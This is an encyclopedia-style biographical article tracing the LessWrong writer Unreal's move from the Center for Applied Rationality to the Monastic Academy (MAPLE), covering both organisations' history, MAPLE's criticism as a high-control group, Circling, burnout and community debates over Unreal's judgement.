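# The LessWrong writer Unreal's account of their path from the Center for Applied Rationality to the Monastic Academy

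## The two organisations and the written record

Unreal is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. In January 2015 they took a workshop with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. They later joined its staff as a researcher and instructor, left in what they call "a burnt out state", and went to train at the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), a Buddhist-inspired residential centre in Vermont. Unreal tells most of this in an autobiographical essay, *a path out of insufficient views*, which they wrote while still in training. They present the path as a single search for truth.

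People at both CFAR and MAPLE have worried about existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, and thought that the way to reduce it was to train minds. The two places otherwise seem to have little in common. CFAR came out of a culture of probability estimates and explicit models, while MAPLE's residents chant before breakfast.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

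Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.) CFAR's main program is a four-and-a-half-day residential workshop where about 25 participants take classes and then try the techniques on problems from their own lives. One technique is "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the underlying claim on which both their opinions depend. Another, the trigger-action plan, ties an intended habit to a specific cue.

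CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (Salamon, 2025). Salamon's fundraising post later that year, *What's going on at CFAR?*, puts total attendance at around 1,900, counting some people more than once. Many of those who attended were Rationalists, members of the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists who had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good paid a good share of the fees, which were then $3,900 a person.

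CFAR had ties to work on AI risk from the start. Salamon had worked on AI risk since 2008, when by her estimate the field amounted to perhaps five full-time jobs, and she took up CFAR partly to give people doing this work a community in which they would feel less alienated. In July 2015 CFAR ran a summer fellows programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* describes the programme as fairly successful at recruiting MIRI staff. The same year the Future of Life Institute, which also works on AI risk, recommended a grant of $111,757 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students.

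The aim became official in December 2016. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that the poor collective thinking of AI safety's supporters was a bigger problem than a shortage of supporters. CFAR would therefore try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups already working on existential risk. She named AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. CFAR would teach these people general skills without pushing its own opinions about AI, because she thought making AI safe was a research problem on which nobody yet had opinions worth copying.

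Some readers disliked the new focus. In the comments under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, one who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had gone partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Another worried that staff and guests would now feel pressure to accept that AI safety mattered instead of working the question out for themselves.

Salamon has since come to share a version of that worry. She writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she mostly judged participants by whether they might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the culture, and that she was too tired to take much interest in anything else about them. Funding encouraged the same focus, since a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. She recalls working sixty hours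 a week or more, and says that many instructors "had very hard times". Unreal, who worked there during part of this period, writes that "something wasn't working".

CFAR became much less active around 2020. It held some free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022, then no standard workshop until November 2025, when it began testing a new format, according to CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program*. Roughly two thirds of the classes are the old ones. Fees now range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and the instructors are all very part-time. Salamon would like people to call the organisation "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so that nobody thinks it is the one official home of the subject. The larger change, she says, is that CFAR no longer works backwards from a goal of improving AI outcomes or recruiting people to AI safety.

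It is unclear whether the new version of CFAR can pay for itself. At the time of the fundraiser, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and was seeking $125,000, with a stretch goal of $200,000. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. If the new approach cannot support itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one. CFAR was still operating in June 2026, when Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop for that autumn in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*.

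The relaunch also drew a public warning from Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who left in 2019. In the comments under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Sabien wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, and that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He added that this did not seem to have been a problem for 95 per cent or more of participants. Salamon mentions his objection in the fundraiser, along with quieter doubts from other former colleagues and a larger number of good wishes.

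### The Monastic Academy

MAPLE's founder and head teacher is Soryu Forall, a Vermonter who trained at a Zen temple in Japan and then at monasteries in India and China. According to *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, a page on William & Mary's site about American Buddhism, Forall created the organisation in 2008, and the monastic community in the town of Lowell started in 2011. MAPLE has also had sister sites, Willow in Canada and Oak in California.

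MAPLE does not fully consider itself Buddhist, but it draws a good deal from two Buddhist schools. One is Rinzai Zen, whose students meditate on koans, short phrases that make no sense on the surface and cannot be solved by ordinary problem-solving methods. The other is the Buddhism of B. R. Ambedkar, an Indian reformer who rejected karma and rebirth as superstition and defined liberation as a society free of poverty and discrimination. Ambedkar's influence helps explain why a meditation centre has a political-sounding mission in its name.

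It is a small place. William & Mary counted nine residents, ten "villagers" and Forall, although hundreds of people have spent months or years there over its lifetime. Residents can come on different terms:

- People in the training programme, known as stewards, follow a fixed daily schedule of chanting, meditation, meals and chores. They cook, look after the buildings and prepare retreats, and they pay no set fee.
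- Coworking residents meditate twice a day and otherwise get on with their own projects, which help to fund the monastery.
- AI residents stay for at least a month to build AI systems meant to benefit humanity, and join the morning and evening sittings.

Forall leads meditation sessions and meets residents individually to discuss their practice. MAPLE describes its work culture as part growing nonprofit and part startup, so a resident might spend one day on a marketing campaign and the next in the kitchen. MAPLE's *Willow Three Month Intensive* offered relational practice, emotional healing, "sense-making" and ethics alongside meditation.

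MAPLE asks for applicants who "care deeply about the existential risks facing life on earth" and describes its purpose as training wise, powerful and loving leaders, which does little to explain how its work would bear on human extinction. The fullest statement of the reasoning is in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* (herschel, 2025), by a former resident who does not accept it. The argument is roughly that the AI race looks likely to end in catastrophe, and although nobody wants that, nobody seems able to choose otherwise, because the incentives all favour continuing. Getting out would take very unusual virtue and skill. Monasteries have long produced a few people whose outstanding virtue even outsiders recognise, but the existing monastic traditions are conservative and premodern, and so poorly placed to grasp a danger of this kind. The argument concludes that a new monastery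 is needed to produce saints who can "apprehend x-risk".

The plan's weak step is the last one, from having saints to having any effect on AI. herschel suggests that the saints might solve the technical problem themselves (which herschel finds "mostly just silly"), spread their wisdom through the technology industry, or somehow change the incentives of the race. A commenter replied that the plan had never made sense, because a group of exceptionally good people would still not be famous, powerful or especially skilled. Someone who had stayed at MAPLE as an AI fellow offered a different interpretation, that MAPLE is designing a trustworthy religion which it can later offer to the people who work most closely with AI and are likely to be the first to lose their sense of meaning.

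MAPLE's plan, like the one Salamon announced in 2016, depends on a small number of well-trained people turning out to matter a great deal. Salamon thought clear thinking was in short supply, whereas MAPLE's teachers think the shortage is of wisdom and virtue.

### Criticism and defence by former residents

Former residents have publicly made serious criticisms of MAPLE, starting with an open letter. In the debate around the letter, a former trainee at Oak argued that the organisation lacked the training and experience to run such an intensive environment safely, and needed substantial outside help.

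A much longer letter, *The high control dynamics at MAPLE*, followed in 2026, written by someone who had lived there for about three and a half years. Its main claim is that MAPLE is a "high-control group", a term from research on cults for a group that governs its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. The writer says many people left with severe psychological problems they had not had before. The writer also credits MAPLE with lasting friendships and real spiritual growth, and calls going there the best decision of their life and leaving the second best. About half of the letter's quotations come from linked recordings or writings, and the rest come from memory. MAPLE has published a response, and someone who attended one of the meetings described in the letter remembers that meeting quite differently.

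A very partial defence of MAPLE comes from herschel, who lived there from 2019 to 2021, came back for six months in 2022 and worked for it remotely throughout 2023. herschel complains that critics judge MAPLE by the standards of secular Western culture and never engage with what it is trying to do. herschel points out that short sleep, intensive indoctrination and heavy social demands are standard in Eastern and Western monastic traditions, and argues that if the stakes are as high as MAPLE believes, some harm to willing participants might be justified, as it is with special forces.

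Yet herschel concludes that the programme is not working and will not work. In herschel's estimate, it traumatises nearly all of its members at least a little, though most arrive already traumatised and leave about as badly off as they came, or slightly better. herschel says MAPLE is careful to get informed consent when people arrive, but makes it very hard for them to maintain dissenting views once inside. Both former residents report harm, so they agree on more than the titles of their accounts suggest. They differ over whether the word "cult" explains the harm and whether the programme's aim could ever have justified it. Unreal, who stayed, has defended MAPLE in their comments.

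### What Unreal has written

Unreal's account comes from a 2018 post on Circling, a 2019 post on rest, the 2024 autobiographical essay and a handful of comments, mostly replies to readers of the essay. Circling is a group practice in which people notice and describe what it is like to be together in the moment.

Unreal borrows the terms "System 1" and "System 2" from psychology, where they mean fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. Unreal uses "view" or "worldview" for any fixed set of beliefs or concepts through which a person sees and decides, whether scientific or religious. An "egregore", a word used around both LessWrong and MAPLE, is a belief system or institution that is carried by many minds and behaves as if it had aims of its own.

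Writing of this kind is good evidence of what Unreal believes and how they understand their own past. The posts of 2018 and 2019 are especially useful because Unreal wrote them years before the essay and could not have shaped them to fit its conclusions. The comments also help, because readers kept asking what the essay meant and Unreal kept correcting them. In *All of Unreal's Comments + Replies*, Unreal rated one reader's attempt to restate the idea, giving the opening paragraph three out of ten and the rest two.

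The essay is much weaker evidence of what happened. Unreal was looking back over many years from inside the training they had come to prefer, and a person in that position will tend to see the earlier stages as steps towards the present one. They give a month for the first workshop but not for joining CFAR, leaving it or arriving at the monastery. The essay includes no accounts from former colleagues at CFAR or fellow residents in Vermont, who might well describe events differently. Unreal half concedes this when describing their first speech at the monastery, a scolding about the importance of building better models of the world. "I think they were listening politely?" they write. "I don't know."

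## From a first workshop in 2015 to leaving CFAR

Unreal had only recently discovered effective altruism and rationality when they went to the CFAR workshop in January 2015. Right afterwards they started a weekly group to read the Sequences, the long series of essays on which LessWrong was founded. "It was like a Bible reading group, but for Rationality," they write. By their account the group did well, many members became good friends, and some went on to share houses. Unreal made the Bible comparison in 2024, after coming to think of secular worldviews as religions, so it may not describe how the group felt at the time.

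"After a couple years" Unreal moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined CFAR as a researcher and instructor. That would put the start around 2017, soon after Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on existential risk. Unreal says they were "not very mission-aligned" on AI risk, though, and still do not know why CFAR hired them. They doubt that they were much good at contributing or collaborating, but hope they "contributed something".

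The hire may be less mysterious than Unreal makes it sound. CFAR still meant to teach general thinking skills, and Unreal had relevant experience from keeping a weekly reading group going. Unreal does not offer this explanation. They say little about the work, recalling only "many joys and hells", a community full of "drama and trauma", and a lot of personal growth through practices they learned at CFAR and elsewhere.

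### From explicit reasoning to the body

Unreal had earlier believed that people should each look after their own preferences, say clearly what they wanted and go and get it. That view had collapsed before they found rationality, and they had no good replacement for it. At CFAR they came to believe in "a moral imperative to model the world precisely and accurately", which meant building the model from every experience and piece of information and continually improving it.

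The duty to use all the data eventually led Unreal away from CFAR's usual methods. A hunch, a tight stomach or a flash of dislike is information too, so a model built only from deliberate reasoning (System 2) leaves out much of what a person knows. When Unreal began paying attention to these intuitions and feelings (System 1), they concluded that most of the "juice" of motivation, will and decision-making was there. System 2 was a useful addition, but it "wasn't the driver of the system".

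Feelings could drive most decisions without being a good guide to what is true, so the argument has a gap. Unreal's original principle was only that System 1 should be counted as evidence. That is no reason to trust it more than other evidence, and a careful modeller might well decide to trust it less.

In practice Unreal's interests moved a long way from logic, goals and probability. They list trauma and phenomenology (the close description of experience from the inside), along with several frameworks that many Rationalists regarded as eccentric:

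- Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts with their own wishes and fears.
- Kegan levels, the psychologist Robert Kegan's stages of adult development.
- Spiral dynamics, a theory that sorts the values of people and whole cultures into stages.
- The chakra system, a scheme of energy centres in the body that comes from Indian religious traditions.

Some people stopped taking Unreal seriously because of this. Unreal also faced a more specific criticism at CFAR, that they let personal attachments guide their reasoning and search for truth. Unreal now thinks the criticism was right, but also thinks they were right to doubt colleagues who were too attached to heuristics, measurement and other System 2 tools. Unreal gives no example of a belief that either side got wrong because of its attachments, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

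### What Unreal wrote about Circling in 2018

The essay describes this change several years later, while Unreal's post *Circling*, published on 16 February 2018, shows it under way. The post drew 275 comments on LessWrong. Unreal wrote it as a self-described rationalist with more than 400 hours of practice, spread over about a hundred circles, many in three-day blocks. In the comments they said they had tried all the main schools, had passed a six-month training course with one of them, Circling Europe, the year before, and were a teaching assistant on the next course.

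Others at CFAR shared Unreal's interest in Circling. A staff member later recalled that the organisation had spent a good deal of time on it for a while, and one commenter on the post had first encountered the practice at a CFAR workshop.

To start a circle, usually four to twelve people sit down together, though Unreal mentions groups as small as two and larger than fifty. They often agree on some principles, such as "Own your experience" or "Stay with the level of sensation". A facilitator opens and closes the session and keeps time, but is otherwise mainly an especially attentive participant. The group then has something like a conversation about the experience of being together.

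An "organic" circle has no set topic, and anyone can try to direct the group's attention. In a "birthday" circle, the group picks one person and tries to imagine being them, while each member also notices what it is like to try. When attention drifts, the facilitator brings the group back to that person, much as a meditator returns to the breath.

Unreal thought the practice could train a person to do three things:

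1. Get into a state where they are open to an update, meaning a change in what they believe.
2. Ask the world for the relevant data in a straightforward way.
3. Receive the answer with all their faculties working.

Unreal demonstrates this on the reader. Just as the post reaches the question of what Circling has to do with rationality, they break off to say that they feel afraid and imagine the reader getting bored or starting to judge them. Saying this openly is a Circling move. The fear rests on assumptions about the reader, and Unreal points out that they can test those assumptions without working out what they are. In a real circle, they could ask, "are you feeling bored?" and hear the answer while they were still afraid, which is when Unreal thinks the frightened part of them is best able to learn from it. They might take the answer in, disbelieve it or find that it has no effect on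 them.

For the first step, Unreal borrows from a CFAR class called Comfort Zone Exploration. They picture a fence with possible dragons on the other side and a part of themselves that is scared to look. They walk alongside that part, get a little closer, wave their arms above the fence, peek over and touch it, feeling the fear throughout. They don't force the scared part over the fence or tell it to shut its eyes. In their experience, a stressed nervous system takes in new information better than a calm one.

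The second step can fail because people are polite. A bored listener may well deny being bored, especially to someone who has just confessed to being afraid of boring them. Unreal's third step partly addresses this, because receiving an answer does not mean believing it. They try to notice the smallest flinch of discomfort, even when they can't say what it means, and can then mention it and watch how the other person reacts. They also watch for their own mind's defences, which have included falling asleep in circles, losing the ability to follow a sentence and becoming "aggressively confused or bored". Unreal thinks people who do not normally feel their emotions or bodily sensations would need to work on that first.

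Unreal found Circling most useful when combined with more formal techniques. They would use something like Internal Double Crux, a CFAR method for resolving a conflict between two parts of oneself, to find a hidden assumption, and then test it in a circle. Their example is the belief that nobody can understand them, or would want to if they could. A circle can provide a counterexample, but it is a poor guide to how people in general would behave, since everyone present has chosen to try to understand each other.

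When pressed in the comments to explain the link with rationality, Unreal gave an argument close to the ethic they later described in the essay. They argued that other people are part of the world and hold pieces of the map that nobody could collect alone. System 2 is not enough for forming accurate beliefs, they said, because most beliefs are nonverbal and unconscious. A person therefore needs both systems to learn properly from others, and a strong emotional reaction is a sign that important data may be coming. The comment is good evidence that Unreal did not invent the CFAR-era philosophy in hindsight for the essay.

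It is much weaker evidence that Circling makes anyone's beliefs more accurate. Unreal was open about this, asking why, if the practice is real, it has not taken over the world, and answering, "I dunno because my inside view says it is?" One commenter who had circled once suggested nearly the opposite mechanism, that a circle helps insecure people feel safe and accepted, and that people who feel safe argue less defensively. Unreal's post doesn't show whether any benefit comes from fear or from safety, or whether it lasts after the circle ends.

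Unreal named three pitfalls of Circling. A person can become a "connection junkie", who comes for the closeness and forgets that Circling is meant to seek truth. They can also pick up false beliefs, because a circle makes some things feel unusually vivid. Unreal did not consider this a huge problem for anyone with a good process for correcting mistakes, and advised people to avoid bubbles and join several cultures. A circle can also do real harm if someone opens up in front of a facilitator who cannot handle what comes out. Good facilitators know something about mental health and never push anyone to be vulnerable. If the group seems to be trying to repair somebody, Unreal suggested saying, "I have a story we're trying to fix something."

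Readers thought the list was too mild. One singled out the passage about fearing the reader's boredom and replied that anybody who talks that way is unsafe to know. Another warned that people grabbing for status can use "expressing feelings" as cover, because the group has agreed not to show disapproval, the usual defence against them. Unreal largely conceded this, replying that status games and ulterior motives turn up in circles because the participants are human, and "most of us are not trustworthy".

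They conceded less to the commenters who compared Circling to hypnosis. Unreal was fairly confident that it didn't involve hypnosis, because none of the schools they knew taught trance techniques or recommended books on the subject. The commenter who raised the comparison answered that a preacher can put a congregation into a suggestible state without studying hypnosis. This seems right, and it matters for the pitfall about false beliefs, because a suggestible person would have trouble noticing that they had just acquired one.

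### Burnout, rest and departure

Unreal was burning out at CFAR, and their 2019 post *Rest Days vs Recovery Days* describes what they tried to do about it. The post began as a comment on an EA Forum post about burnout. Readers told Unreal months later that they were still thinking about the comment.

On what Unreal calls a recovery day, a person is too depleted to do much except sleep, watch television, play video games or scroll on a phone. Unreal doesn't condemn such days but says they don't refresh anybody. Video games were a particular trap for Unreal, who liked games about optimising systems. These kept their mind solving problems much as it did at work, but the problems were easier and could actually be solved. The games became an escape from the harder problems at CFAR.

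A person needs to have some energy already to take a rest day. The main rule is to do whatever they feel like at each moment, with no meetings, no promises to attend a party and nobody relying on them to be available. Unreal might cook, walk in a park, draw, visit an aquarium or see friends. Unreal wanted these days to be "sacred", meaning protected from work, money, social expectations and the pressure to improve. They warned that someone who spends every weekend recovering and never rests risks burning out.

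Unreal's method for choosing what to do came from the same turn towards the body as their interest in Circling. They applied Focusing, a technique for attending to vague physical feelings, to their stomach. To choose a meal, they imagined each possible food next to their stomach and noticed whether the feeling was closer to "nah" or "yes that". The feeling in their mouth sometimes differed, because it depended more on flavour. They used the same method to decide between the park and an afternoon of sketching. In the comments under *Rest Days vs Recovery Days*, Unreal describes an "ongoing battle between the head and the stomach" in which society tends to favour the head.

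Unreal would not rely on the stomach to buy a house, plan a party or do any work. People who prefer rules could follow a version of the Jewish Sabbath that another LessWrong writer had drawn up, with candles at sundown on Friday and no work, spending or browsing until Saturday evening. Unreal worried that someone following too many rules might never find out what rest is like for them. Someone with too few might do a little work one week because they felt like it, then again the next, until working on rest days became normal.

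Many readers found the distinction useful, although several disliked the names, as did Unreal, who later suggested "Zombie Days" for recovery days. One reviewer liked the idea but asked how many people had tried it and how much rest they needed, which nobody had measured. Unreal found "some refuge" from their own burnout in the distinction but could not escape the effects entirely. They later credited monastic training with ending the pattern.

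The post also suggests a more ordinary explanation for the burnout than the essay does. In 2019 Unreal wrote about obligations, work pressure and never properly stopping, which fits Salamon's memory of sixty-hour weeks. In 2024 they discussed the burnout at the end of a passage on where truth comes from, as if it had resulted from looking in the wrong place. The two explanations could both be true, but the earlier one needs fewer assumptions and would also apply to many tired people who have no philosophical troubles.

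Unreal gives the departure a single sentence in the essay and does not say whether it followed a particular dispute or decision. They must have left before the spring of 2019, because in the comments under *Dependability* (Unreal, 2019), a post from 26 March of that year, they were already writing about the residents of "the monastery here". If they joined CFAR around 2017, they stayed about two years at most.

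## Training at the Monastic Academy and what Unreal says it changed

After CFAR, Unreal "ended up landing" at a Buddhist training centre that claimed to care about existential risk. They write that they couldn't really say why they went, since that kind of place didn't interest them, but they give some partial reasons. CFAR had taught them to try things and see what happened, and they had a vague idea that meditation might help. They also liked the oddity of a monastery that talked about existential risk. They couldn't tell how serious the talk was, but it made them feel a little more at home.

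Unreal was 30 when they arrived, though the essay doesn't give a date. They had just burnt out of a demanding job, which might explain their decision to go better than any of the reasons above, though Unreal doesn't say so.

Unreal now laughs about their first speech to the residents, a scolding about models. They recall that they couldn't look directly at their listeners. They weren't bothering to model the residents, even while telling them how much modelling mattered.

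### Getting to "nope"

Before the monastery, Unreal's philosophy of life had changed every few years, at ages they list as 4 or 5, 14, about 21, 25 and 27. In training the changes sped up. While still living by one worldview, Unreal would find it proved wrong and drop it, then drop the next one faster. The discarded views include Christianity and the idea of life as a game to win, though Unreal had lost some of the views before arriving. They also include much of what Unreal had believed or explored around CFAR, such as the duty to build models, the inner parts of Internal Family Systems, the chakras, and the idea that a person is made up of System 1 and System 2.

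Unreal treats this as the skill of getting quickly to "nope" when a person believes they have figured everything out. Getting good at it took Unreal years. They warn readers not to try it alone, because someone without guidance "could go nuts", and tell them to find a proper teacher or join a monastic training centre.

Unreal says much less about what the training consists of from day to day. Residents go on retreat once a month, and coming out can be a shock. Unreal also meets privately with their teacher, and in one meeting the two reached an impasse where Unreal could not find a single sentence that would get through to him. In the essay, Unreal calls the academy an "ethical feedback-based community", which suggests that residents tell each other where they are going wrong.

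The essay doesn't explain how any of the views Unreal dropped at the monastery was "proven wrong", though it does explain how they lost some earlier ones. They gave up Christianity, for example, after noticing how much the major religions overlap and concluding that people had made them up. The omission is serious for anyone trying to judge the training, because dropping beliefs quickly is only an improvement if the beliefs are false. Unreal would probably reply that every worldview fails sooner or later, but this general argument explains little about what happened to them in Vermont.

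Unreal says they still hold some fixed views and have not "actually resolved this yet". Their goal is Enlightenment, strictly defined as living in complete accord with the truth, always and without mistakes. They don't think most people need to attempt this, but they suggest it for people who feel sick about AI because nobody seems to have a clue, and who feel compelled to find real answers.

### The changes Unreal reports

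Unreal says training ended their burnout. When a commenter under the essay complained that Buddhism tells people to avoid suffering by dismantling their motives, and that some people then stop trying to do things, Unreal replied that they used to suffer from burnout "all the time" before Buddhist training and had dismantled that pattern after a lot of effort. They asked whether this counted as dismantling their motives, and suggested that the culture that keeps burning out healthy young people may be what really destroys motivation.

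Leaving a job with long hours would help most people with burnout, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. But MAPLE is not restful, judging by herschel's remarks about short sleep and heavy social demands. If Unreal stopped burning out under those conditions, something besides a lighter workload probably changed. It could have been the meditation, the company, the fixed schedule or a different kind of work, but Unreal's comment doesn't show which.

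They also report feeling differently about existential risk. Salamon had posted a list of hypotheses about why CFAR had not got farther in building an art of rationality, and Unreal replied that the problem was harder than the list made it look. The more clearly people see the world's situation, they wrote, the more horrifying it becomes, and most people struggle even to face that horror. This was part of why they trained at MAPLE, they said. "I seem to be saner now about x-risk," they wrote. They said they could accept that time was running out without feeling anxious or needing to tell a more hopeful story, and that they still wanted to help even though they had little need for hope.

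Unreal's remark about still wanting to help is meant to show that they are calm because they see the danger clearly, not because they have stopped reacting to it. The essay gives this some support. At CFAR they were "not very mission-aligned" on AI risk, and when they arrived in Vermont they were unsure what the monastery meant by it. By 2024 they were writing that AI could destroy all life, and that this made finding the right answers more important than ever. So their concern about AI seems to have grown after they left CFAR, which had made AI risk its focus, although AI also advanced a great deal in those years.

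The essay's broadest claim is that Unreal relies on views less and therefore "crashes" less, makes fewer mistakes and sins less. The essay gives no examples of mistakes they used to make and now avoid. It does mention a testimonial from Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, who called the change in Unreal since 2015 perhaps the most dramatic he had ever seen in an adult. This is the best outside evidence in the essay, and Tyre was not a follower of Unreal, since he argued with them at length in the comments. However, the period he describes starts with Unreal's first CFAR workshop, so some of the change may have come from CFAR, Circling or getting older.

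Ben Pace, a friend from the rationalist community, took the claim about views to mean that Unreal now relied less on explicit theory and more on intuition, as he did. Unreal said this was wrong. They now consider both System 1 and System 2 unreliable, and say they are guided by a "wisdom" that belongs to neither. This is a change from their CFAR years, when they came to see System 1 as the driver of the whole system.

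The most concrete skill Unreal describes is noticing their own motives. In comments from October 2023, Unreal says they try to track why they are doing something before and while they do it. They say they can generally tell when they want to avoid something, get away with something or deceive someone, or are talking only for the sake of talking. They watch especially for motives that tend to go unnoticed, such as fear, envy or a wish for somebody to get hurt.

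Unreal sometimes notices halfway through a question that they began asking it for a bad reason, and they change the motive before they finish. They compare this to shifting one's stance in a martial art, rather than swapping one sentence in their head for another, such as "I wanted to gossip" for "I want to help". They call this a practice they have developed and don't say how much of it they learned at MAPLE. It resembles what they did in circles in 2018, when they tried to catch the smallest flinch of discomfort, except that they now check whether the impulse is a decent one as well as what they might learn from it.

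### The argument over MAPLE and people's judgement

Some rationalists suspected that the monastery had harmed Unreal's judgement. In a 2021 thread about CFAR, Unreal had objected that the LessWrong writer jessicata pointed to the many people CFAR and the Monastic Academy (MAPLE) had in common as though this proved something. But Unreal agreed that there was something interesting about former CFAR staff turning to traditional religion, counting three cases, including their own, and conceded that jessicata's intuition about MAPLE was "not entirely off".

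Unreal had heard about a conversation in which somebody said that people who go off to monasteries sometimes go nuts, and asked whether Unreal had. The other person said no, which satisfied the questioner. Unreal says this didn't make them angry or sad, but they disliked it because the questioner seemed to want a quick update to their own picture of the world and to have no concern for Unreal as a person. Pace, who had taken part in some talk of this kind himself, suggested discussing it in writing, and he and Unreal did so on LessWrong over two days in October 2023.

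One commenter defended such questions, arguing that people need to be able to check on things like this without first having to care about the person as a friend would. Unreal answered that gathering information carries a moral responsibility, and that a casual question about somebody's sanity can damage relationships even if that person never hears of it. Another commenter objected to the word "crazy", which they thought let rationalists dismiss almost anyone who thought differently, including ordinary religious people. Pace partly agreed, saying it had been unfair to use the word for the mildest of the outcomes he had in mind.

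Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, meant something stronger by it. Over the years he had seen people in and around the community come to believe in demons, threaten others online or plan attacks. He thought MAPLE looked like the kind of place that would produce more such cases, and he was worried about Unreal.

Unreal replied that they had "orders of magnitude more" of the relevant evidence about MAPLE, and more than most of its current and former residents. They said they also had evidence about their own ability to see what was true, such as the feedback they received, who took them seriously and how often people backed away from them. But they saw no point in sharing the details, because people could take anything they said in MAPLE's favour as further proof of brainwashing. People would then take Unreal less seriously, and Unreal would be even less inclined to explain.

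Habryka answered that in every case he knew about, he would have been wrong to believe people who told him they and their organisations were fine. He argued that people say much the same thing whether or not they are in trouble, so the assurance could not help him tell which was true. Unreal called this a strawman because they had never asked anyone to take them at their word. They added that they were frank by temperament and would readily talk about the crazier parts of themselves.

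Habryka's argument against assurances is a good one, but it doesn't apply to evidence. He accepted this and said that concrete facts about everyday life at MAPLE would change his mind, though he couldn't predict in which direction. Unreal's fear of being trapped is understandable, but their silence left him with little information to judge by.

Unreal surely knew far more about MAPLE than Habryka did. But if a place can distort people's judgement, a resident has to use that same judgement to decide whether it has. Feedback from other people helps, especially from outside the monastery. Residents are also badly placed to see what happens to people after they leave, and the harshest reports about MAPLE come from former residents.

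Pace linked to an article about how common strong evidence is, and Unreal took this as a way of dismissing whatever they might say. Pace explained that he meant Unreal could well have seen strong evidence, and could well be right to feel confident that they were in a healthy environment. Unreal corrected their comment and said they were embarrassed by the misreading, which they thought reflected something about their state of mind on the subject.

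Unreal then apologised to Habryka for the tension and said they had hoped for some reconciliation, or at least to find out where the two stood with each other, rather than an argument. They also said they had little interest in rescuing MAPLE's "shoddy reputation" among rationalists. Unreal said they kept coming back to LessWrong because they remained "deeply devoted to the rationalists", felt a kinship with them that they had found nowhere else, and could relax around them in a way they couldn't around other people.

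As part of this devotion, Unreal holds the rationalists to the highest standards because, in Unreal's view, they have taken on responsibility for the whole world. Unreal claims to hold themselves to standards at least as high. Unreal wrote that friends concern themselves with each other's conduct. Anyone who knew Unreal personally was free to write them off, but Unreal asked to be told, ideally in person.

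### Invitations to visit

Unreal has since invited several readers to see MAPLE for themselves. One, who had stepped back from AI safety work to focus on "directly addressing suffering", asked whether visitors needed an AI safety project. Unreal said that anyone could come, that guests visited all the time, and that addressing suffering was a good description of what the monastery was doing.

Another reader asked whether MAPLE thought it had an advantage over all the moral philosophers who had tried to work out what is good. Unreal said it had a significant advantage over nearly all of Western philosophy. They admitted this was a bold claim and suggested a visit, saying the advantage was easier to show than to explain. They also said they could not claim that MAPLE was anywhere close to solving the problem.

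A reader who had given up both AI risk and a job in quantitative trading commented on the 2024 essay that they were on the same path as Unreal and might train at a monastery. Unreal suggested a week or so at MAPLE, or its programme of one to three months. They described it as "not very traditional" but a good training system that supports deep practice. Unreal added that tradition has many benefits and that the reader should go to Asia if they wanted it.

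## How Unreal connects the two kinds of training

Over several years, Unreal worked out how CFAR's training relates to MAPLE's, mostly while replying to other people. Early on, they stopped caring much about the word "rationality". By the time they reviewed their 2018 post on Circling, they had done more than 1,000 hours of the practice. They still agreed with most of the post, but were less clear about what Circling had to do with rationality, because they had lost touch with what "rationality" was.

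Unreal still cared about most of what rationalists care about. They said that truth-seeking, model-building and winning (a LessWrong term for achieving one's goals) mattered a great deal to them, but that the word "rationalist" now felt small and incomplete. They also still thought Circling could teach people how beliefs form and change. Like meditation, it could help people notice how their own perception works and then see through it.

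One reader took this as suggesting that Circling, or something that tends to come with it, moves people away from LessWrong-style rationality, which might be good or bad for their thinking. Unreal answered that rationality could always be discarded on the way to its twelfth virtue, alluding to an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the last virtue of rationality has no name. On this reading, a good rationalist might well stop using the word "rationality". Somebody whose thinking had got worse might also stop using it, so Unreal's answer doesn't settle the reader's question.

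Unreal saw much less of a link between the organisations themselves. In 2021 they objected to talk of an overlap between CFAR and MAPLE, saying that only two CFAR employees had ever trained at MAPLE. One was Unreal, and the other did a two-month apprenticeship a couple of years after working at CFAR. Some CFAR workshop attendees had trained at MAPLE or Oak, but Unreal wouldn't say most of them had worked with CFAR. MAPLE and Oak had also talked to a few CFAR people after applying for effective altruist grants. Unreal called the gap between the two worldviews "pretty large".

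Two employees are hardly a pipeline. If CFAR and MAPLE are connected in any interesting way, the connection has to be in the ideas.

### Why CFAR did not get farther

Salamon guessed in *Comment reply* that CFAR was limited by much the same obstacles as self-help groups and the human potential movement. Unreal worried that a naive reader would conclude that CFAR just wasn't very good at its job, and replied with a list of reasons the job was so hard.

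Some of these reasons concern the students. Few people may have had the right starting qualities, and it was unclear what those qualities were or whether suitable people would resemble each other. CFAR couldn't train everybody, so it had to evaluate people. But many rationalists had grown up treating their intelligence as a large part of their worth, and they disliked being told they weren't suited to the work.

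Unreal also thought that the training might take ten years to show results. If so, instructors would learn very slowly whether their methods worked, and they might change the course for the worse because someone seemed to be progressing quickly. This is plausible, but it would make any confident verdict on CFAR premature, including the verdict that it fell short, because hardly any of its workshops were ten years old when Unreal wrote the comment.

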